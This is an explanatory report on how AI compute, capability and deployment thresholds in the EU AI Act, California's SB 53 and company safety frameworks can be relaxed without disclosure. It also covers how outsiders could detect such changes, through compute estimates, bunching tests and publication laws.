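# Detecting undisclosed changes to AI compute, capability and deployment thresholds

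## What AI thresholds are and how they can be relaxed without notice

An AI threshold is a stated level of compute, capability or deployment at which a duty, restriction or safeguard begins to apply. Governments write thresholds into law to single out the few models they consider most dangerous. AI developers write them into safety frameworks, which are published policies where a company states which capabilities would worry it and what it will do if it finds them. Whoever sets a threshold can usually loosen it. An undisclosed relaxation is a change that makes a limit less strict, in law or in practice, without an announcement to the people who rely on it, who might be customers, other governments, rival developers or the public. Their chances of noticing depend a good deal on which kind of limit has changed.

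### Compute, capability and deployment

Compute thresholds are the easiest to state. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can handle a wide range of tasks) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text of the rule, still gave that figure in its July 2026 version. The presumption puts the model in a class "with systemic risk", whose providers must evaluate their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

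A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Both laws use the total number of operations. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of speed, and the German trade article *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* criticizes even official documents for confusing the two.

For most large language models a short formula gives a usable estimate of the total. It appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

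C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 reflects how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations as the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more as the training algorithm works backwards to see how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

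6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The model would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside SB 53. The example is realistic, since *Neu* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, and overstates the total for designs that use only some of them. A developer can also estimate the total from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running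 for six weeks. Providers may choose either method so long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model whose true total was just over the 10^25 threshold.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a current example. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed the Astra model at that level, the first the company had put there. Astra had scored 100% on an exploit-writing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into training,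 so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI based its decision on all this evidence together, so an outsider cannot recalculate the result with a formula, as they could for training compute with 6 × P × D.

Deployment conditions are the safeguards or approvals that must be in place before anyone may use or release a model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Such conditions do sometimes delay a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. However, the word "sufficiently" still gives OpenAI wide discretion over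 how much risk reduction is enough.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Nine policies also included conditions for halting deployment, though the two groups of nine differ slightly.

California's SB 53 links the three kinds of limit. A developer must publish and follow a safety framework if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, the mitigations tied to them and how the developer reviews both before deployment. Loosening the compute rule therefore loosens the other two as well. If a developer's models never count as passing 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 never makes its capability thresholds binding.

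### Six routes to a looser limit

There are at least five ways to loosen a limit besides the most obvious one, rewriting the number. Several of the examples here can be documented because they were public when they happened, but someone could use the same methods without disclosing it.

1. Change the number. Between the draft and final versions of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission raised the line for counting as a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.
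2. Change a definition. When a developer "distils" a large model into a smaller one that imitates it, the European Commission leaves the large model's training out of the small model's total, and it warns that its list of such exclusions may change.
3. Grant a variance, meaning permission for one party to depart from a rule that still binds others. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access to frontier models under the US government's review process, and no published criteria for choosing them.
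4. Reclassify a case. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and if the Commission agrees, the systemic-risk duties end.
5. Stop measuring or enforcing. OpenAI's April 2025 framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported, so a model could improve at either without crossing any threshold in it.
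6. Leave the wording alone and read it differently. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model without safeguards that a watchdog believed its framework required, and explained that the requirement covered only models with a further capability.

The routes can substitute for one another, so monitoring only one could miss a change. The Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to one. If the Commission wanted fewer models in the systemic-risk class, it could raise the number, which everyone would notice. It could also keep the number and accept more providers' arguments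 that their models don't belong in the class, with much the same result for the providers who succeed.

The European Commission could accept more arguments for release from the duties without changing its mind, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission does not treat that as a fixed level, so the bar rises as the best models improve. A provider could fail to win release for a model in one year and succeed with an equally capable model two years later, under identical text. This could happen without anyone hiding anything or having an amendment to announce. As a partial safeguard, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

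The routes also overlap. SB 53 requires a public report on a new frontier model no later than its deployment, but "deploy" excludes giving the model to a third party for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. If a developer gave a model to several hundred companies and called the programme an evaluation, one could describe that as reclassifying the release or as reading "primary" generously. Either way, the report would not yet be due, even though the text of the statute had not changed.

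### Relaxation by the rule-maker and breach by the regulated party

A relaxation happens when the body with authority over a limit makes it less strict, so a developer that follows the looser version is complying. In a breach, the limit is unchanged and the developer fails to meet it. Evidence of a relaxation tends to be in the rule-maker's amended texts, waivers, decisions on individual cases and enforcement files, while evidence of a breach tends to be in the developer's training logs, test results and records of safeguards. An investigator who searches only one set of records can easily miss what happened or misjudge it.

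The two can look identical from outside. Suppose someone establishes that the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation is on sale in the EU and that its provider performs none of the systemic-risk duties. There are at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Relaxation or breach? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider first released the model in the EU before 2 August 2025 | Neither: the AI Act gives older models until 2 August 2027 | The date of first release |
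| The Commission accepted the provider's argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities | A lawful reclassification by the rule-maker | The Commission's decision and its reasons |
| The Commission has privately decided not to pursue cases of this type | Relaxation in practice | How the Commission has handled similar cases |
| The provider undercounted its compute or never notified the Commission | Breach | Training records and the notification, if there was one |

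The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The absence of penalties during that year was therefore no sign that the Commission had relaxed its enforcement. A long absence since then has begun to be evidence of that, though so far only weak evidence.

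Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly. If so, a company that assumed otherwise could be in breach without knowing it.

Company frameworks blur the distinction more than laws do, because the company that must obey the limit also wrote it. The February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about this distinction. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The watchdog group The Midas Project said that this rating triggered special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have implemented them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had clarified in the safety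 report published with the model that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which it believed the model lacked.

If the sentence always meant that, OpenAI neither relaxed its rule nor broke it. If it meant what the Midas Project took it to mean, OpenAI did one or the other when it released the model. The difference matters legally, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework but forbids it to violate the one in force. If OpenAI had published an edited sentence before the release, the Midas Project would have had little to allege. The timing of the clarification is the strongest point against the company, but it is also what we would expect if nobody had noticed the ambiguity until OpenAI had to apply the sentence to a model.

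### What a detector needs

Detecting an undisclosed relaxation takes a record of the old limit, evidence of present practice, and someone independent who can see both.

The record of an old threshold is easily lost. When the European Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose AI, it added a footnote to the final guidelines that acknowledged and explained the change since the consultation but omitted the old value. A reader with only the final document would not know that the threshold had moved tenfold, and would need the consultation draft or a law firm's record of the change to find out. Where a government never publishes a threshold, outsiders have no baseline. De Mooy makes this complaint about the US review of frontier models and points out that such extensive secrecy is a choice, since export-control officials for decades published their thresholds for encryption and computing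 hardware while keeping their assessment methods classified.

Developers hold most of the evidence of present practice. A provider that crosses 10^25 FLOP must send the Commission its compute estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how it made the estimate, but the public doesn't receive this information. Outsiders can estimate compute as 6 × P × D only when a developer has disclosed both the parameter count (P) and the number of training tokens (D). California's legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty. It told the state's Department of Technology to review each year who and what the law covers, and to consider the "external verifiability" of the definitions, meaning whether anyone besides the developer can check them.

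An independent investigator without access to a company's internal records can establish only part of a case. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project had the framework's text and OpenAI's published safety report, which were enough to spot a mismatch and make a specific allegation. It did not have the internal assessments behind OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The office of California's Attorney General, which is responsible for enforcing the law, told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

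## How the design of a threshold determines whether a change can be seen

AI thresholds are commonly written in four ways, which give outsiders very different things to check. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is close to a plain fixed number. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a legal presumption that a provider can rebut. Relative thresholds compare a model with the best models of the day, and the rest describe a capability in words.

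| Design | What an outsider can check | How the limit can move under unchanged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Whether the number has changed and, roughly, which models exceed it | Better algorithms, more work after training, a new counting rule |
| Rebuttable presumption | The number, but not the exceptions unless the regulator publishes them | The regulator accepts more arguments |
| Relative standard | The wording, and the actual level only if someone publishes the models used for comparison | Somebody releases a better model |
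| Capability in words | The wording and any published test results | The assessor picks different tests or a different pass mark |

The AI Act combines three of these. Its fixed number triggers a presumption by the Commission that a model has "high impact capabilities", which is a relative standard.

### Numbers and presumptions

Anyone can check a published number in a minute. The European Commission's online text of Article 51 gives its version date, 27 July 2026, and marks passages that a recent amending law added or changed. The paragraph containing the 10^25 figure is not marked as added or changed.

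The presumption is harder to track, because the European Commission can accept a provider's case for releasing a model from it. Under *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP. An outsider could therefore know a model's training compute exactly and still not know its legal status.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, subject to protections for trade secrets and confidential business information. It doesn't require a list of models whose providers successfully argued against that classification. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is missing from the published list, readers can't tell from the list alone whether its provider won that argument, invoked confidentiality or failed to notify the Commission, or whether the Commission has begun to apply a higher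 threshold in practice.

### Relative standards and capabilities in words

A threshold defined relative to the most advanced models changes whenever someone releases a better one, even if nobody decides to change it. The unpublished US framework reportedly covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this definition "a moving relative benchmark".

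The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to the day the definition was written, the threshold stays fixed and more models meet it each month. If it refers to the day of each assessment, the threshold rises over time and only a handful of models ever meet it. An official could release dozens of models from review by switching from the first reading to the second, without changing the text.

A relative standard can be written so that outsiders can follow it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, suggests tying the line to the largest known training run, for example by setting it ten times lower. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, show how such a line would have moved. Before February 2025, the largest run for which Epoch gives a figure was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra,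 at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the line at 5 × 10^24. When xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, the line would have jumped to 4.6 × 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both at about 3.8 × 10^25, would have fallen below it that day, although neither their developers nor the regulator had changed anything. Anyone with the formula and Epoch's table could have worked out what had happened. Outsiders can also follow the rule Epoch uses in its own database, where a "frontier" model is one that was among the five largest by training compute at its release.

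A threshold set relative to the largest training run appeals to regulators because the number of models it covers stays small. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 11 notable models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run by 2030, and that 235 models would have passed a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP by then.

Thresholds that describe capabilities in words leave the most to judgement. A reader can spot an edit by comparing two versions of the text, but the limit in practice also depends on which tests the assessor runs and what counts as passing. Suppose a threshold covers any model that "reliably" completes a certain kind of cyberattack. A developer that used to count five successes in ten attempts as reliable, and now requires eight, has relaxed its threshold without editing the text. De Mooy proposes a remedy for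 the US review that would also work more widely. The government would publish the categories of capability that trigger review and the standard of evidence it applies, and keep only the technical details of its tests secret. Outsiders could then at least notice a change in the standard of evidence. De Mooy would judge the remedy a success if developers could predict, before training ends, whether their models will face review.

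### How a fixed number erodes

A fixed number has the opposite weakness. It stays the same while the capability it corresponds to rises, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A developer that stops just short of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would then get a model about as capable as one that would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the year the EU's number dates from. The limit would in effect have loosened, because much more capable models would escape the duties.

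More models also exceed a fixed compute threshold over time, because developers use more compute to train them. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to figures that Erben and colleagues cite. An unchanged threshold can therefore seem too lax to someone worried about the models below it and too strict to someone concerned with how many models exceed it.

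The second source of erosion is that developers have shifted work to after pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data. Post-training (later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek's R1, on an estimate in the same study. Take a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and the same proportions. Its total is

8.5 × 10^24 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP,

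which is over the EU line if post-training counts and under it if not. Some gains escape either way. The AI Act's recital on the subject covers activities meant to enhance a model before deployment, so the extra computation that a reasoning model spends while answering users stays out of the total. De Mooy adds that developers can deliberately structure their training to stay under a threshold, and she concludes that compute works as a screen but does not define risk.

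The rule for counting compute matters nearly as much as the threshold number. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. Adding up the compute for all ten gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest gives 10^25. They recommend counting only the largest because it is practical, but admit that a developer could use this rule to hide FLOP. The EU's detailed counting rule is in an annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines rather than in Article 51, so someone who watched only that article would miss a change to the rule.

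### The dispute over 10^25

The drafters of the AI Act expected its compute threshold to become outdated. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the article names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It sets no date for an amendment, and governments and experts have been arguing about it for almost two years.

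*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that France asked in January 2025 for the threshold to be updated before the duties took effect that August. By July, Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief EU countries in September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, the news service MLex saw an internal Commission note listing a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed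 to an update.

There has been little public sign of movement on the compute threshold since. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement, met on 23 November 2026 to scope its first work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists areas that include evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but not the compute threshold. This is weak evidence that the threshold is not under review, since Commission staff could be reviewing it without the panel.

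Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to show regulators the most advanced models early should rise with the frontier, while one meant to cover every model above some level of capability should fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues favor the first kind. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend moving the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. But Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80 across its scenarios. On the middle figure, the new threshold would by then be too low to single out the top 10 to 20.

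This dispute was possible because France, Germany, Bengio and the trade press could all see the threshold number and tell that it had not changed. The Commission's thinking was not public, and they learned of it through a leaked note.

### Counting models from outside

To check how the EU threshold works in practice, outsiders need their own count of the models above it. Epoch AI's page on these models, in a copy from 24 November 2026, lists 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch names 22 others that it thinks fell below the threshold but can't rule out. The page is out of date, since its newest entries are from mid-2025. A forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) implies about 77 such models by the end of 2026 and gives a median of 165 by the end of 2028, with a 95th percentile of 306.

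Epoch AI searched recent releases from developers with enough hardware, models with high benchmark scores, and large models that people often download. It estimated training compute either from parameters and data or from hardware and training time, where developers had disclosed them. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models.

Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve relating score to compute on models whose compute it knew, then used the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. It tested the method by leaving models with known compute out of the fit and estimating their compute the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. In one test, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above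 the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

### An illustration: inferring a moved limit from missing names

In a hypothetical example, an outsider estimates a model's training compute at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of a factor of three either way. That width is realistic, since Epoch's range for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is similar. The model is not on the Commission's list, and the outsider wants to know whether the Commission has quietly stopped applying the 10^25 threshold.

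Errors in these estimates are better treated as ratios than as differences, so the calculation uses logarithms and assumes a bell curve. Ninety per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, which gives

standard deviation = ln 3 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.67

distance from the estimate down to the line = ln 1.5 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.61 standard deviations.

About 27% of a bell curve lies more than 0.61 standard deviations below the mean, so there is about a 27% chance that the model never reached 10^25, in which case its absence is proper.

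Suppose the outsider initially thought there was a 10% chance that the Commission was privately using 10^26. This model would almost certainly be missing if it was, but would still be missing 27% of the time if it was not. The absence is therefore about 3.7 times as likely if the limit was moved. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise from 10% to about 29%, which gives her a reason to ask questions but not a strong case that the limit was moved.

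Now suppose that five such models are missing. The result depends heavily on whether the five estimates went wrong separately or together.

| Errors in the five estimates | Chance that all five models are really below 10^25 | Her belief in a moved limit (10% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.15% | 99% |
| Half of the variance shared | 4.5% | 71% |
| Entirely shared | 27% | 29% |

Five models are no better evidence than one if their compute estimates share the same error, and there is good reason to expect that they do. Epoch notes that benchmark scores would probably overstate the compute of a later model, because developers have learned to reach the same score with less. An outsider who used an old curve to estimate compute from the scores of five new models would overestimate all five and wrongly conclude that they were missing from the list.

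Several models can also be legitimately absent from the list for the same reason. If the Commission accepted one argument for a whole family of models, for example, they would all disappear from the list together. The table does not account for successful arguments or confidentiality.

Models with estimated compute far above the threshold provide better evidence. With the same factor-of-three range, a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 has only a 0.8% chance of being below 10^25. Its absence would be stronger evidence against an unchanged threshold than three independent absences at 1.5 × 10^25. An estimate from disclosed parameters and data is better still, because its errors are smaller and depend little on any benchmark curve.

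### Bunching and density tests

Another approach is to examine the whole distribution of models instead of individual ones. When duties begin at a threshold, some developers will stop just below it, and economists have long looked for the same behaviour among taxpayers. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, examined US tax returns around the incomes where the tax schedule changes and found a clear cluster at the first such point in a tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied Pakistan, where crossing a threshold raised the tax on a person's whole income, and found both a cluster below the threshold and a gap above it. A compute threshold resembles the Pakistani case because crossing it triggers all the duties at once.

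To measure bunching, a researcher draws a histogram, fits a smooth curve to the parts away from the limit, and counts how many more cases fall just below the limit than the curve predicts. A density test is conceptually simpler. McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, estimates the height of the distribution just below and just above a cutoff and checks whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. He found no break in the vote shares of candidates for the US House of Representatives, whom nobody expected to control their totals that precisely, but a clear break in roll-call votes in the House, where leaders can count votes beforehand.

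A shift in where models cluster could, in principle, reveal that a regulator had privately moved a threshold. If officials told developers that only models above 10^26 FLOP would attract attention, the cluster under 10^25 should shrink and a new one should form under 10^26.

There are far too few frontier models to detect dodging reliably by counting how many fall just below a threshold. Suppose ten models land close to the threshold and, without any dodging, each is equally likely to fall on either side. At the usual 5% level, a simple test signals dodging only if nine or ten of them fall below. If half of the developers who would have gone over the threshold hold back instead, which is a lot of dodging, each model has a 75% chance of falling below, and the test detects this only about 24% of the time. With 100 models, it would almost never miss dodging on this scale. Epoch's table has nine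 models between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, collected over several years, and it leaves out those known to be below the threshold, so it couldn't support the test by itself.

Estimation error also makes a cluster below the threshold harder to see. If outside estimates have the factor-of-three range from the illustration, a model with a true total of 9 × 10^24 has about a 44% chance of being estimated above 10^25, so a real cluster would be spread across both sides of the line. The Commission is better placed because providers send it their own figures. But those figures are self-reported, like the incomes of the self-employed in Saez's data, so a cluster might reflect favourable calculations rather than smaller training runs. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups raised a related objection, that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and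 asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Features that make a change visible

Because outsiders can infer so little, it matters a good deal whether the rule-maker writes the threshold so that a change is plainly visible. The first requirement is a public number. For a relative standard, this would mean naming the comparison models and publishing the level they set. For a capability described in words, it would mean publishing the tests and the pass mark.

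A compute threshold needs a published counting rule that covers at least post-training, combined models and any exclusions. Otherwise, a rule-maker can keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but change which compute counts towards it.

Each version of a threshold needs a date, and old versions should stay available. Outsiders can then check which version was in force when a developer released a model, and tell whether the threshold had changed or the developer had violated it. This matters most for a threshold defined relative to a changing quantity, because it can move without anyone deciding to move it. If a regulator recalculated such a threshold every six months, it could publish the new figure each time.

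Finally, the text should name who may change the threshold, interpret it or grant exceptions. Article 51 says that the Commission may change the number, so governments that want a different one know whom to press. A fixed review date would make the article more useful. The Commission must now update the threshold "when necessary", so there is no date on which anyone could show that it had failed to.

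## Legal duties on governments to publish a changed threshold

A public threshold is only useful to outsiders if whoever changes it must publish the change. The EU, California and the US federal government all have laws that require this. These laws work well when a government edits the text of a rule, but much less well when it applies the same text less strictly.

### Changing the EU's number

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law, but it would find this very hard to do quietly because it has to follow the procedure in Article 97 of the AI Act.

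1. The Commission consults experts whom each member state has designated.
2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council (where national governments sit) at the same time.
3. Either institution has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. One objection is enough to stop the act. It can take effect sooner only if both say that they will not object.
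4. The Commission publishes the act in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, as the EU treaties require for any regulation.

If the Commission voted on 1 February 2027 to raise the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations, the change would ordinarily take effect no earlier than May, or August if Parliament or the Council wanted more time to review it. The 27 member state governments and 720 members of Parliament would have the text in the meantime.

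Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power altogether. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either of them opposes the renewal. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the five years end, so by about the start of November 2028. That deadline is the closest thing to a review date for the threshold.

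According to the European Commission's text of Article 51, the same procedure applies if the Commission wants to add benchmarks and indicators to the compute threshold. It also applies if the Commission wants to amend the criteria for designating models not covered by the compute threshold. It doesn't apply if the Commission decides to leave any of these unchanged. In February 2026 the Commission moved the designation criteria down its list of priorities for the year. The public knows this because *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal document.

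### The list of systemic-risk models

By early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties on systemic-risk models began, the Commission did not appear to have published the list of these models that Article 52 requires.

The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement on 2 August, mentions a newly published list of more than 180 signatories to a code on labelling AI-generated content. It links to guidelines, codes and templates, but not to a list of models. A week later, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin were still working out which models belonged in the class. Their *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol because of the models' size, technical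 advances and place at the frontier. The researchers probably wouldn't have needed to argue this if they could have consulted a published list.

The exception for trade secrets can protect training runs that rivals don't know about. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends, so a complete public list could reveal those runs. But this is a poor reason to withhold the names of models already on sale.

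The European Commission's text of Article 52 sets no deadline for the first list and doesn't say what each entry must contain, so a bare list of names would seem to satisfy it. Even a bare list would help outsiders notice removals. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model, and if the request succeeded, the model's name would be missing from the next edition. Outsiders also need a list before they can look for models that should be on it but aren't.

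### The 2026 Omnibus

In 2026, the EU publicly and substantially relaxed the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, so the public had about eight months' warning.

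The largest change delayed the start of most duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also weakened a duty on companies to "ensure" that their staff understand AI well enough. Companies now need only support the development of that understanding. Some changes made the rules stricter, including a ban on apps that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

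The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a draft from the negotiations, helps readers compare versions by showing additions to the Commission's proposal in bold, deletions struck through and anything new since the previous compromise underlined. That draft was marked "LIMITE", which restricts circulation, so the public may have seen it later than the negotiators did. The Council released another draft under its own policy on legislative transparency.

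The negotiations also gave the high-risk rules fixed start dates. Under the original proposal, the start date would have depended on when the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, with a latest possible date as a backstop. Fixed dates are easier for outsiders to check than a judgement about whether standards are "available", which could have shifted the start by months without any amendment to the law.

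However, the Omnibus also gave the Commission a new power to limit the Act's application in sectors whose own laws contain equivalent AI requirements. The Commission must do this by delegated act, so Parliament and the Council will get the same notice and the same three months to object as they would for a change to the 10^25 threshold.

### California's yearly review

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is set in statute, and no agency can amend it. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year and recommend to the legislature whether and how to update them. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

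The statute favours definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before they start training. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. A looser federal threshold could therefore be used to argue for loosening California's.

A secret change to California's threshold is close to impossible, because a recommendation to change it has no effect until the legislature passes a bill. The state constitution requires a bill's final text to be online for at least 72 hours before the vote, unless the governor declares an emergency. That notice period is far shorter than the EU's three months, though most bills spend months in committee first.

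Enforcement is much easier to change in secret. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53. If the office privately decided to pursue only developers above 10^27 FLOP, the statute would not require it to announce the decision. The office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and an outsider would get the same answer if the office had made such a decision.

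### US federal publication law

Section 552 of title 5 of the US Code requires federal agencies to publish their generally applicable rules, policy statements and interpretations in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, along with each amendment or repeal. This requirement would apply to any AI threshold that an agency adopted by regulation. An agency that raised a published threshold for everyone without publishing the change would violate it.

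Section 553 adds a notice-and-comment procedure. The agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, considers them, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its purpose. The rule normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication. But a rule that "grants or recognizes an exemption or relieves a restriction" is exempt from this wait, so a relaxation can take effect on the day it is published. The exemption makes sense if the wait is meant to give companies time to comply, since they don't need time to comply with a looser limit, but it can leave people who relied on the old limit no time to adjust after the final rule is published.

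Several exceptions matter more for AI. Agencies do not have to use notice and comment for military and foreign affairs functions, or for interpretations and policy statements, though they must still publish any of the latter that apply generally. Section 552 exempts properly classified material. Its duty to publish in the Federal Register covers only matters of general applicability, so it does not cover a private export-control letter to one company.

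Neither section covers the president, because the Supreme Court held in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992) that the president is not an "agency". However, a separate statute requires the government to publish executive orders with general effect. For example, the Federal Register published President Trump's January 2025 order revoking President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

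### The sanction for not publishing

Section 552 itself bars an agency from using a rule it should have published, but did not, against anyone who lacked actual and timely notice of it. In Morton v. Ruiz (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused welfare payments to Ramon Ruiz because he lived off his reservation, relying on a restriction in an internal manual. The Supreme Court ruled for Ruiz, in part because the bureau had never published the restriction.

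This sanction is arguably useless against a secret relaxation. It works as a defence for someone the government is penalizing or turning down. An agency that secretly stops applying a threshold penalizes nobody, and the developers who benefit have no reason to complain, so no court gets a case in which it could apply the sanction.

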